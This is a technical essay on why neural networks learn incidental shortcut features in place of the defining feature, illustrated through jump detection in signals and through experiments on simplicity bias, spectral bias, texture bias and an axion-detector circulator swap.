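Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Penalising large outputs restored the curved boundary, but longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not.

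Starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that when the training and test signals share the same strongest feature, starvation keeps the network from learning weaker features that might only fit chance patterns in the training set. It should therefore help a detector trained on large jumps over faint backgrounds and harm one trained on small jumps accompanied by a large offset that predicts them.

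### Simple features and two-way jumps

Amplitude is only one source of availability. Another is the shape of the rule needed to use a feature, which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. The simplest features need one piece, a single threshold with positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other. If the two classes alternate in k separate stretches along a feature, the feature is called a "k-slab" and needs k − 1 pieces.

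By this measure, a jump that can go up or down is more complex than an offset. Suppose all jumps have height 1 and come at the midpoint, and let c be the mean of the second half minus the mean of the first. Signals with a jump have c near −1 or 1, and the rest have c near 0. The classes therefore alternate across three ranges of c, which makes c a 3-slab feature. If the jumps only went up, a single threshold on c would separate the classes, so the complexity of a jump depends on the training set.

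Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about which of two features a network with one hidden layer learns. Each input contains a one-threshold feature and a 3-slab feature, both perfectly predictive, and d − 2 numbers that are noise. The network soon reaches almost zero test error, and by then its weights on the one-threshold feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the 3-slab feature, which have hardly moved from their random starting values. The theorem covers only a short period of training, with d large and at least about d² examples.

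Their experiments suggest that longer training may not help. They trained several kinds of network on inputs with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To test whether a network used a feature, they scrambled it by replacing its value in each test input with the value from another input chosen at random. Accuracy fell to chance when they scrambled the simple feature, but didn't change when they scrambled all the complex features at once, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy with the same number of examples when the simple feature was missing.

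The same happened with images that combined a handwritten digit and a photograph. One class paired 0s with cars, and the other paired 1s with trucks. Four well-known image networks used only the digits, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4 per cent of the time when it could not use the digits.

In another experiment the simple feature was right only 95 per cent of the time, while every complex feature was a perfectly predictive 7-slab. The networks still relied on the simple feature. They scored between 94 and 95 per cent on test data, and scrambling the simple feature again reduced them to guessing. The linear two-cue model suggests that the exceptions should have pushed them towards the perfect features, but that model has only two weights and can't memorise exceptions. The networks apparently memorised most of them, since they scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent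 on the training data. A few contrary examples therefore don't guarantee that a large network will switch to the defining feature.

It is unclear how far these results extend to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because "feature" had no general definition. They propose a rigorous one for networks with a single hidden layer. Jump signals are artificial too, so the lack of a definition matters less here. But a two-way jump at a fixed position is only a 3-slab, while the experiments with many features used 5-slabs and 7-slabs.

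Simplicity bias is also compatible with the successes of trained jump detectors. After rescaling, the signals that Li and colleagues used had no simple feature that gave the right answer for most of the jumps. The experiments without the simple feature show that networks can learn more complicated features in that situation.

### The smallest jump detector

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed such a contest mathematically from random starting weights to a trained network. Each input consists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). If we think of these two numbers as the level of a signal before and after its midpoint, the label indicates whether there was a jump.

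The third number is a shortcut. It equals the label except in a share λ of cases, and the remaining d − 3 numbers are random. The smallest ideal network for the task has four ReLU units, which together compute

½ (|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

The first term is the CUSUM statistic for two readings, up to a constant factor. The whole expression is +1 when there is a jump and −1 when there isn't, and it doesn't depend on the shortcut.

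The shortcut starts training with a large advantage. It correlates directly with the label, whereas neither x₁ nor x₂ does on its own, because jumps go up as often as down. A unit can start to learn the jump only because its random weights are already slightly aligned with x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂. In the first phase, the weights for the jump and for the shortcut can both grow exponentially, but the constant push that starts this growth is about √d times smaller for the jump, ignoring logarithmic factors.

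Later the shortcut also suppresses the jump. Once the weights on the shortcut are large, most examples have large margins and contribute less to the gradient, as in gradient starvation. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network then classifies nearly all examples that fit the shortcut correctly and nearly all exceptions incorrectly. This still holds after the network has trained on roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

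The proof requires exceptions to become rarer as d grows, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. It covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on fresh examples at every step. For a fixed share of exceptions, the evidence comes from simulations with 100 inputs and an idealised calculation for a single unit. When exceptions were common enough in the simulations, several units switched from the shortcut to the jump after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. The result can therefore depend on when training stops.

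In the idealised calculation, once the shortcut has reached its equilibrium, the weights for the jump grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.40 if 10 per cent of examples are exceptions (λ = 0.1), 0.09 if 1 per cent are, and 0.014 if 0.1 per cent are. When exceptions are rare, a network may therefore need far more training to learn the jump, even if it eventually does.

### Two kinds of frequency

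Networks also have a well-known tendency, called spectral bias, to learn low frequencies first. These are frequencies of the function that the network computes, not frequencies in the signal. Spectral bias therefore doesn't imply that networks learn jumps late, even though jumps are sharp and so contain high frequencies.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to take a number between 0 and 1 and return the height of a curve at that point. The curve was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the lower-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Unlike in the two-cue model, amplitude did not decide the order.

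Rahaman and colleagues' explanation is that a network's output can change rapidly with its input only if its weights are large, and gradient descent increases the weights gradually. They also found that when they randomly disturbed a trained network's weights, the fast waves deteriorated much more than the slow ones.

If this network were trained to reproduce a signal with a jump, it would probably learn a gentle slope first and sharpen it later. A jump detector instead takes the whole signal as input and outputs a score, so spectral bias concerns how quickly that score changes as the signal changes.

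The frequency a rule responds to in a signal can be very different from the frequency of the rule itself as a function of the readings. A weighted sum with the weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on responds to the fastest oscillation that a series of readings can contain. But it is a linear function of the readings, so it has the lowest frequency a varying function can have. Another rule might round the average reading to one decimal place and output "jump" if the last digit is even. It uses only the average, which is the slowest component of the signal, but its output flips repeatedly as the average rises. Spectral bias predicts that a network will have trouble learning the rounding rule but not the weighted sum.

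It does predict a mild disadvantage for two-way jumps. As the difference between the two halves of a signal goes from −1 to 1, the correct output changes from "jump" to "no jump" and back, whereas the correct output for the sensor's offset changes only once. The function for the jump therefore varies more, which agrees with the count of straight pieces.

Networks do not seem to learn the frequencies in their input in a fixed order. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, created four sets of small images from random mixtures of frequencies. Each set had four classes, one of which contained frequencies from only one band. That band differed between the sets, from the lowest quarter of the spectrum to the highest. In all four sets, the network generally recognised the single-band class best in the first few training steps, even when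 that class contained only the highest frequencies.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in photographs of ten kinds of object. Photographs of zebras had unusually strong middle and high frequencies compared with the other classes, while those of hummingbirds were weak at almost all frequencies. The network learned both classes faster than the rest. The researchers didn't control the frequencies in these photographs, so something else about zebras and hummingbirds may have made them easy to learn. The artificial images are better evidence that a classifier first learns whichever frequencies best distinguish a class.

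### Jumps, phases and higher-order statistics

Any signal is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its size) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The phases, rather than the amplitudes, make a jump sharp, because they line up so that all the waves rise together at the same point. In a signal of 100 readings that steps from 0 to 1 in the middle, the slowest wave has an amplitude of 31.8 in the usual units, the wave with three cycles has 10.6 and the one with 49 cycles has 1, so most of the jump is in the slow waves. Shifting each wave at random would keep these amplitudes but replace the jump with an irregular curve.

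In signals whose statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of readings. The phases affect only higher-order statistics, which involve three or more readings at once. Two made-up classes of signal show what a network misses if it learns only the pairwise correlations:

- Every signal in one class starts at 0 and jumps once, by +1 or −1, after a randomly chosen reading from the first to the 99th.
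- Every signal in the other class starts at 0 and wanders, adding an independent normal step with variance 1/99 before each new reading.

In both classes, every reading averages zero. The average product of readings i and j is also the same in both, (i − 1)/99 for i ≤ j, so these averages cannot separate the classes. The classes do differ in the average fourth power of the last reading, which is 1 for the jumps and 3 for the wandering signals.

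A network can do the usual task of separating jumps from flat signals using only products of pairs of readings, because the squared CUSUM statistic at any position is a sum of such products. But a network that relies only on these products may mistake a wandering background for a jump, because training didn't require any other information.

In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) found that a small network learned to use amplitudes before phases. They trained it to tell photographs of cotton from photographs of lace, using patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and tested it on patches that kept their own amplitudes but had phases from the other class. At first the network did about as well on these mixed patches as on normal ones, so it was using only the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the mixed patches than on normal ones, which shows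 that it had begun to use the phases.

Learning from higher-order statistics alone can take a lot of data. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone et al., 2023) studied inputs of d numbers from two classes with the same averages and pairwise correlations. One class was Gaussian noise, and the other differed only along one hidden direction, where the values were not normally distributed. With unlimited computing power, about d examples are enough to detect the difference, but a broad class of practical algorithms need about d², if an unproven conjecture holds.

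In their experiments, neural networks succeeded with about d² examples, while a method that trains only the last layer over fixed random features did no better than guessing. Networks therefore learn such features by adjusting their inner layers. Székely and colleagues found a similar dependence on higher-order statistics in a simple image model by Ingrosso and Goldt. They also describe an earlier experiment in which removing the higher-order correlations from a training set of small photographs lowered the test accuracy of several networks by up to 65 percentage points.

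Ricci and colleagues obtained a higher figure for the number of examples needed to learn phases. In their model, each input has N readings, and one class differs from Gaussian noise only in the phase of a single frequency. By design, this difference doesn't affect averages or pairwise correlations, and first appears in statistics that involve four readings. If all frequencies are equally strong on average, a single unit trained once on each example makes no progress with far fewer than N³ examples (a million for signals of 100 readings), but succeeds with far more than N³ log² N.

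Real networks do much better on photographs, in which slow waves are much stronger than fast ones. When Ricci and colleagues set every amplitude in the cotton and lace patches to one, learning started much later. When they instead gave both classes the amplitudes of cotton, learning started much sooner than with every amplitude set to one, although the phases were still the only difference between the classes. A deep convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs showed the same pattern. Strong slow waves can therefore speed up learning even when they carry no information about the label.

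The proposed explanation is that such inputs vary mostly along a few directions, which training finds quickly. If the informative phase belongs to one of the strong waves, the network then has only a few directions to search. In a simulation with 300 readings, a single unit first picked up all the strong waves and later dropped the uninformative ones. It had found the strong waves after about 100,000 steps, but its error began to fall only after about a million, so a network can be learning even while its error curve is flat.

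Ricci and colleagues describe the acceleration as proved in their conference abstract, but in the full paper they state it as a conjecture because they did not calculate one of the terms a proof would need. They expect the number of examples needed to grow only slightly faster than N.

This may matter for how one prepares signals for a jump detector. Jumps and wandering backgrounds both have strong slow waves, which should help a network learn to tell them apart. Taking differences between neighbouring readings removes this advantage, because it turns a jump into a spike and a wandering background into noise that is equally strong at all frequencies. Since it also suppresses smooth backgrounds, it could make those easier to ignore and wandering ones harder. But the N³ result concerns a change to one phase, whereas a jump lines up the phases of all the waves. A network should need far fewer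 examples to learn a jump that stands out clearly from the noise.

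## What happens when an incidental feature also predicts the label?

A network first learns whatever reduces its error fastest, so an incidental feature that predicts the label can take the place of the feature that defines the class. In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Laura Thesing, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen conjecture that networks classify well because they learn "false structures", rules that are simpler than the ones people use but usually give the same answers. If they are right, a network trained on jumps will normally learn something other than the jump.

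### False structures

They illustrate the idea with a person learning the word for "fire truck" in a foreign language. The person looks at many photographs and hears the word whenever one shows a fire truck. But every photograph of a fire truck also contains a small horizontal blue line, and no other photograph does. Based on these photographs, the word could mean a fire truck, a horizontal blue line, a blue line at any angle, or a line of any colour. Distinguishing these meanings requires new pictures, such as ones with the line removed, rotated or recoloured.

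The formal definition starts with a set M of possible inputs and a list of properties, exactly one of which is true of each input. For jump detection, the properties are "has a jump" and "has no jump". The function f gives the correct label for every input in M. A false structure, relative to a training set T, is a function g that uses different properties and meets two conditions:

- g(x) = f(x) for every x in T
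- g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one x in M that is not in T

In the made-up data set with two sensors, the rule "has the offset" gives the wrong label for 100 of the 1,000 signals, so it is not a false structure. It would be one if the offset occurred with every jump and nowhere else.

The definition covers good rules as well as bad ones. Suppose every jump in a noise-free training set has a height of at least 0.5. A rule that reports any jump higher than 0.1 fits all the training signals and misses only very small jumps, but it counts as a false structure, like the offset rule. Thesing and colleagues acknowledge that the definition doesn't measure how far g is from f, and suggest using the probability that the two disagree.

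Almost any training set has false structures in this sense, so their existence is little evidence of which rule a network will learn. The conjecture is that current training "forces the neural network to learn a different (false) structure" with three properties. It correlates well with the correct labels, so the network is accurate. It is unstable, so tiny changes to an input can change the answer. It is also simpler than the intended rule, so the network can learn it from fewer examples.

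### Two experiments with a hidden cue

In the first experiment, each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. x₁ lies between 0.74 and 1, and the label depends on whether 20/x₁, rounded up, is odd or even. The label changes six times across this range. In some training sets, x₂ was 0.0001 for one label and 0 for the other, so x₂ alone was enough to predict the label. In the others, x₂ was always 0.

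The researchers trained four networks and tested each with and without the cue in x₂. A network that relied on the cue would give the same label to every input once x₂ was 0.

| Training examples | x₂ in training | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | gives the label | the cue |
| 5,000 | gives the label | the cue |
| 5,000 | always 0 | neither rule |
| 10,000 | always 0 | the intended rule |

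The cue x₂ was so small that a network using it alone would need a combined weight of 10,000 on it to change its score by 1. But the rule for x₂ needs only one threshold, while the rule for x₁ needs six. Simplicity apparently mattered more than amplitude here. In the linear two-cue model, both rules were equally simple, and amplitude decided which one the model learned first.

The second experiment resembles jump detection more closely. Each input was a 32 by 32 pixel image of a light stripe, three pixels wide, on a dark background, and the network had to classify the stripe as horizontal or vertical. In the 60 training images, every pixel was 0.01 darker than normal if the stripe was horizontal and 0.01 lighter if it was vertical. People can't see this difference, but it changes the sum of all 1,024 pixels from 96 to about 86 for horizontal stripes and 106 for vertical ones.

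The network classified all 1,000 test images with the same shading correctly. When the researchers reversed the shading, it got all 1,000 wrong. This shows that the network consistently relied on the shading, since choosing at random would have given a score of about 50 per cent. The shading is an offset, like the one from the made-up sensor, but it was only one-fiftieth of the contrast between the stripe and the background.

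Even in this simple case, the researchers could not say exactly which rule the network had learned. When the shading was about two thirds as strong as in training, the network correctly classified 98.5 per cent of the normally shaded images and 0.6 per cent of the reversed ones. A network that only checked whether the sum exceeded 96 would still have scored 100 and 0 per cent.

These experiments show that a network can ignore an obvious feature in favour of one that people can't see, but not that training forces it to. In both cases the cue predicted the label for every training example, so nothing in the labels favoured the intended rule. Without the cue, a network trained on 10,000 examples learned the intended rule, which is a counterexample to the conjecture if one takes "forces" literally. The first experiment also used only one network for each training set, and the study of phases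 of matter found that networks with different random starting weights can learn different rules from the same data.

Thesing and colleagues also rely on a theorem about instability. For certain tasks, some of the networks that fit the training data best are right on every training and test input but wrong on other inputs arbitrarily close to the training data. The theorem proves that such networks exist, but not that training finds them. They also cite image networks that change their answer when a single pixel changes. This shows that the networks don't classify as people do, but it doesn't identify the rule they use. Instability is also an unreliable sign of a shortcut in signals, because a network that relies on a sensor offset of 10 will not change its answer when the readings change slightly.

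The conjecture therefore describes a real risk but overstates how general that risk is. Jump detectors trained on normal noise also worked on Cauchy noise, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks never learn the intended feature.

### Changing the statistics of a photograph

The cues in these experiments were artificial. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, looked for similar behaviour in ordinary photographs. They reasoned that training and test photographs share many superficial statistics, so a network could do well on both without learning anything about the objects.

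The researchers used two collections of small images, one of house numbers and one of ten kinds of object. An image, like a signal, is a sum of waves, and they made two altered versions of each collection. In one they removed the fastest waves, and in the other they removed about a tenth of the waves, chosen at random but the same for every image. Their sample images show that the objects remained easy to recognise. They trained networks on one version and tested them on all three, counting the original.

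No network trained on a single version did well on all three, and accuracy differed by up to 28 percentage points between test sets. Networks trained on the original images lost 18 points or more on images without the fastest waves. Increasing the number of layers from 92 to 200 hardly helped. Training on all three versions together closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the networks what the objects are. They think it only made the networks less sensitive to these particular changes.

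The results show that the networks were sensitive to the frequencies in the images. It is less clear that they relied on something other than the objects, because removing high frequencies also blurs the objects' edges. A network that had learned to use sharp outlines could therefore lose accuracy on blurred images.

This matters even more for jumps, because the fast waves make a jump sharp. If a noise-free signal of 100 readings steps from 0 to 1 in the middle, keeping only the waves with up to 11 cycles reduces the largest difference between neighbouring readings from 1 to 0.24, but reduces the largest CUSUM value only from 5.0 to about 4.8. A network that compares neighbours might therefore stop reporting a jump, while one that computes CUSUM would still report it. But the filter has turned the jump into a steep ramp, so "no jump" may be the better answer. For jumps, this filter can't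 test the effect of changing only an incidental feature, because it also changes the dominant one.

### Texture, shape and two kinds of test

Another way to find out which feature a network uses is to test it on images in which two features indicate different labels. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images that had the shape of one object and the texture of another. When they gave a cat the skin of an elephant, the standard network ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" the highest probability, 63.9 per cent. People tended to answer according to shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

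The preference for texture depended on the training data. The same type of network learned to rely on shape when it was trained on a version of ImageNet with altered styles. So the original network could have learned shape, but its training images apparently made texture more useful or easier to learn.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion about texture. They have three objections to the mixed images:

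- The "texture" often included colours and fragments of outlines, so the network may have responded to those.
- The texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave it more area than the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons with the silhouettes of objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

They weakened one kind of feature at a time, instead of mixing two objects, and measured the remaining accuracy. A smoothing filter reduced texture but kept most edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into squares and shuffled them, with a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for the shapes of parts. They tested several networks and 20 people on 800 images from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on normal images.

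| | Texture reduced | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 89 | 87 | 24 | 99 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95 | 96 | 76 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy with texture reduced, but only 28 per cent with local shapes disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training reduced this reliance in ResNet-50, but EfficientNet, also trained with a modern procedure, remained highly dependent on local shape.

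The two figures for ResNet-50 are not directly comparable because the alterations differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid left about 18 per cent of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced accuracy further. Shuffling also creates new edges where the squares meet, and these may lower a network's accuracy even if it doesn't rely on the original shapes. The comparison with people is fairer, since they saw the same altered images. People lost less accuracy than the basic ResNet-50 in both cases, so this network depended more than people did on both texture and local shape.

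Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between preferring a feature and needing it. For example, a made-up detector might add 2 points to its score if a signal has the sensor's offset and subtract 2 if it doesn't. It also adds 1 point for a jump and subtracts 1 if there is none. A positive total means "jump". In training, every signal has both features or neither.

When the offset and the jump indicate different labels, the detector always follows the offset. But if we hide the offset so that it contributes nothing to the score, the detector still gets every signal right, because the jump alone determines the sign. The detector therefore seems to rely on the offset when it is present, but not to need it. It will work on a new sensor whose readings leave the offset's contribution at zero, but it will fail on one that adds the offset to signals without jumps.

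Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which makes sense because texture helps to identify a field from above. Convolutional networks therefore don't seem to have a fixed preference, and a feature that was incidental in one kind of data may be important in another.

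### Varying predictivity and availability separately

In photographs, we can't separate how well a texture predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, so Hermann and colleagues created artificial data in which they could set the two independently. Each example had a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each feature's values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for one label and −μ for the other. A feature's predictivity, meaning how often it gives the right label, is then Φ(μ), which is 90 per cent for μ = 1.28 and 85 per cent for μ = 1.04.

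They multiplied each feature by an amplitude and a fixed random pattern of 100 numbers, then added the two patterns. The result resembles a signal of 100 readings with two overlapping shapes.

The two features were correlated even among examples with the same label, so an ideal classifier would use both. If the core feature is right 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, the ideal classifier gives the core feature's original value about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut's. Amplitude doesn't affect the ideal classifier, because it can divide each feature by its amplitude. The researchers defined a network's shortcut bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's reliance. To measure reliance, they gave the network 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features and compared how closely its answers followed the sign of each feature.

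When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, the networks preferred the one with the larger amplitude. They still gave too much weight to a shortcut that was right only 85 per cent of the time when its amplitude was 64 times that of the core feature, and this bias grew with more layers. Networks with ReLU units were more biased than purely linear ones. That difference fits the linear two-cue model, which eventually stopped favouring the larger cue.

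Using several approximations, Hermann and colleagues also derived that a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplitude and μ. If one feature is right 85 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, the network is more sensitive to the less reliable one once its amplitude is more than about 1.24 times the other's. This result shows which feature the network favours, but not how much that affects accuracy.

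They found similar effects in images. In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, and the network favoured the larger object even when its colour was less reliable. Another experiment used photographs of birds placed on backgrounds of land or water, where the bird indicated the right label 99 per cent of the time. The more reliable they made the background, the more the network followed it when it conflicted with the bird, and this effect was much stronger than for an ideal classifier. Making the bird larger, removing parts of the background or turning the background grey improved accuracy on these conflicting images. An experimenter can therefore reduce reliance on an incidental feature without changing how well it predicts the label.

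Measuring availability in a trained network is harder when there are several incidental features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that the measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one. The bird photographs, for example, included more land birds than water birds, so always answering "land bird" was itself a shortcut. A low availability score for a suspected feature therefore doesn't show that the network ignores it.

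### Predicting which feature wins

When two features always occur together in training, the labels don't indicate which one the network should use. For a simple linear classifier, we can calculate which one it will follow. Suppose every training signal has either both a jump and an offset or neither, and the classifier's weights are the difference between the two groups' average signals. It outputs "jump" if a signal's weighted sum is above the midpoint between the two groups' average weighted sums.

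Let j be the list of changes that the jump makes to the 100 readings, and o the list of changes that the offset makes. The weights are then j + o. For a signal that has the offset but no jump, the score relative to the midpoint is

½(o + j)·(o − j) = ½(|o|² − |j|²)

where |o|² is the sum of the squares of all the changes in o. The classifier follows whichever feature has the larger sum of squares. This sum acts as the feature's strength, and the difference between two strengths determines both the winner and the size of the score.

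An upward jump of height 1 after reading 50 changes 50 readings by 1, so its strength is 50. An offset of 10 changes all 100 readings and has a strength of 10,000. In noise-free signals, the classifier will therefore report a jump whenever the offset is present and miss every jump when it is absent. It would rely more on the jump only if the offset were smaller than about 0.71. If half of the jumps go down, the upward and downward jumps cancel out in the average signal, and the classifier relies on even a tiny offset instead.

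Networks with hidden layers have no such simple formula, but one can estimate feature strengths from experiments, much as chess ratings are estimated from the results of games. To compare two features, one trains a classifier on examples where they always agree, then tests it on examples where they conflict. One then assigns each feature a number so that the difference between two features' numbers matches the classifier's average score on the conflicting examples. If the numbers fit, they also predict the results for pairs of features that have not been tested.

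Preliminary experiments with a small language model suggest that the strengths of two features can often predict which one a model will learn. The experiments covered 37 features of written passages, such as language, tone and the presence of computer code. For instance, a model that saw only Spanish passages with code and English passages without it learned to classify by language. For pairs of features that were not used to calculate the strengths, the predictions were right about 92 per cent of the time when training adjusted the whole model, and about 96 per cent of the time for linear classifiers that used the model's internal activations.

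But the two methods gave the same features noticeably different strengths, so strength depends on how the classifier is trained as well as on the feature. When two features were about equally strong, retraining the whole model on the same data sometimes changed which one prevailed. Nobody appears to have estimated these strengths for jumps and the incidental features that accompany them.

### Swapping two circulators

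In physical experiments, the equipment is often an incidental feature. Physicists searching for axions, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter, use sensitive microwave receivers. These receivers include a circulator, which passes microwaves from each of its ports to the next in one direction only. In *Identifying environmentally induced calibration changes in cryogenic RF axion detector systems*, Engel, Braine and Boutan (2025) trained a network to tell apart two circulators of the same model.

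For each measurement, a computer chose one of the two circulators at random and recorded how well it transmitted microwaves at 1,000 frequencies. The two circulators' transmission curves looked identical. Because the order was random, gradual changes in the equipment during the day could not have revealed which circulator was connected. But each circulator had its own cables, so the cables predicted the label perfectly.

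The researchers had noticed that the average transmission differed between the two circulators, probably because of the wiring, and they removed this difference before training. They also reduced each measurement to ten numbers, one of which was enough to separate the circulators. The network classified all the test measurements correctly, but this result could not show whether it had learned to recognise the circulators themselves or some remaining effect of the wiring.

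To find out, they exchanged the two circulators and left the cables in place. The network was then right 99.7 per cent of the time. If each label moved with its circulator, a network that recognised the circulators would score close to 100 per cent, and one that recognised the cables would score close to 0. If the labels stayed with the switch positions, these scores would be reversed.

Engel and colleagues write only that they kept the labels the same, which could mean either. They presumably mean that each circulator kept its label, because they conclude that the network had learned to separate the circulators from the wiring. They also found that the measurements shifted somewhat after the exchange, which suggests that the cables still affected the input, but not enough to change the network's answers. On this reading, the network learned the intended feature even though an incidental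 one also predicted the label. Removing the average difference probably helped. Otherwise, the network might have used the wiring, as the network trained on striped images used the shading.

### Jumps that share a height, a position or a noise level

Training sets for jump detectors can contain similar coincidences, especially when a simple program generates the signals. The harm depends on whether the coincidence also separates signals with jumps from those without.

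If every training jump has height 1 and the other signals are flat, height predicts the label no better than the presence of a jump does. But the labels fit both the rule "a change larger than 0.5" and the rule "a change between 0.5 and 1.5", and a detector that learned the second rule would miss a jump of height 3. Simplicity bias favours the first rule, because for upward jumps it needs one threshold instead of two. The network is more likely to miss large jumps if some of the signals without jumps contain ramps that rise by 3. The total rise then separates jumps from ramps, and the network may learn that a signal with a large rise contains no jump.

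A shared position has a more predictable effect. If every training jump comes after reading 50, the network only needs to compare the average of the first 50 readings with the average of the last 50. In a noise-free signal, this comparison gives a CUSUM value of 5.0 for a jump of height 1 after reading 50. For the same jump after reading 80, it gives 2.0, although the largest CUSUM over all positions is 4.0. With a threshold of 2.5, the network would miss every jump of height 1 in the first or last quarter of the signal, but test signals from the same program would never reveal this because their jumps also come after reading 50.

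The noise level can be a shortcut to the label. Suppose the signals with jumps come from an instrument whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the flat signals from one with a standard deviation of 0.5. The spread of 100 readings then identifies the instrument almost without error. A jump of height 1 after reading 5 is much harder to detect, because its expected CUSUM value is only 2.2. A network that measured the spread would therefore make fewer training errors than one that looked for jumps. More training data of the same kind would not correct this.

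Rescaling each signal to run from 0 to 1 would remove most of this difference, because flat signals with different amounts of noise look alike after rescaling. Rescaling would not help if the two instruments had different types of noise, such as correlated noise in one and independent noise in the other.

An exchange like the one with the circulators would show which feature the network uses. The experimenter generates jumps with the quieter noise and flat signals with the louder noise, and labels them by whether they contain a jump. A network that relies only on the noise will get nearly all of them wrong. A network that outputs "jump" only when a signal has both a jump and loud noise will output "no jump" every time, while one that outputs "jump" when either is present will do so every time. Both will score 50 per cent, so the experimenter should count errors on the jumps and the flat signals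 separately.

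## Can a network learn the right feature and still fail on new signals?

Swapping instruments or noise levels can show that a detector relies on the jump and not on a shortcut. It may still fail on signals from a new source, because besides comparing levels, it needs a threshold and a way to handle extreme readings and backgrounds, and training fits all of these to the training signals.

### A threshold for the wrong noise

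A CUSUM test depends on the jump, but correlated noise can make its threshold too low. Suppose the test raises an alarm when its value at a given position is more than 3 standard deviations of the noise from zero. In a flat signal with independent normal noise, it raises a false alarm there 0.27 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that each noise value is half the previous one plus a new normal draw, while the overall variance stays the same. The correlation is then 0.5 between neighbouring readings, 0.25 between readings two steps apart, and so on. In a long segment, this multiplies the variance of the average by

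1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ...) = 3

The standard deviation of the signed CUSUM value therefore rises by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The old threshold of 3 is now 1.73 standard deviations from zero, so the test would raise a false alarm at that position for about 8.3 per cent of flat signals, up from 0.27 per cent.

Only the threshold is wrong. The comparison of levels is still close to the best possible, as it was in the more strongly correlated noise that Li and colleagues used. A random signal of 100 readings with a jump of height 1 at the midpoint has a higher CUSUM value than a random flat signal of the same length about 96 per cent of the time.

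An engineer could correct the threshold using only flat signals from the new source. Raising it to 5.2 brings the false-alarm rate back to 0.27 per cent, but a jump at the midpoint then has to be about 1.04 high, instead of 0.6, to have an even chance of detection. Most of this loss of sensitivity is unavoidable in correlated noise.

A drop in accuracy on a new source is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the wrong feature. A more informative test is whether signals with jumps still get higher scores than signals without them. If they do, the network may need only a new threshold.

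### How to treat an extreme reading

A new threshold is not enough when the shape of the noise distribution changes, because the best way to use each reading changes too. If p is the probability density of the noise, a small upward shift in level changes the log-probability of a reading x at the rate

g(x) = −p′(x)/p(x)

When the noise is independent and the signal is weak, the best detector replaces each reading x with g(x), then compares averages as before. The table shows the result for three kinds of noise, each with a scale of 1. Laplace noise has more extreme values than normal noise, but far fewer than Cauchy noise.

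| Noise | g(x) | A reading of 1 becomes | A reading of 28 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | x | 1 | 28 |
| Laplace | the sign of x | 1 | 1 |
| Cauchy | 2x/(1 + x²) | 1 | 0.07 |

The ideal detector for normal noise uses the readings unchanged. In Laplace noise, it needs about twice as many readings as the best detector to find a weak jump equally well. A detector that uses only the readings' signs is ideal for Laplace noise, but in normal noise it needs about 1.6 times as many readings as the best detector. Both detectors depend on the jump, so "learning the jump" doesn't specify a single function that is best in every kind of noise.

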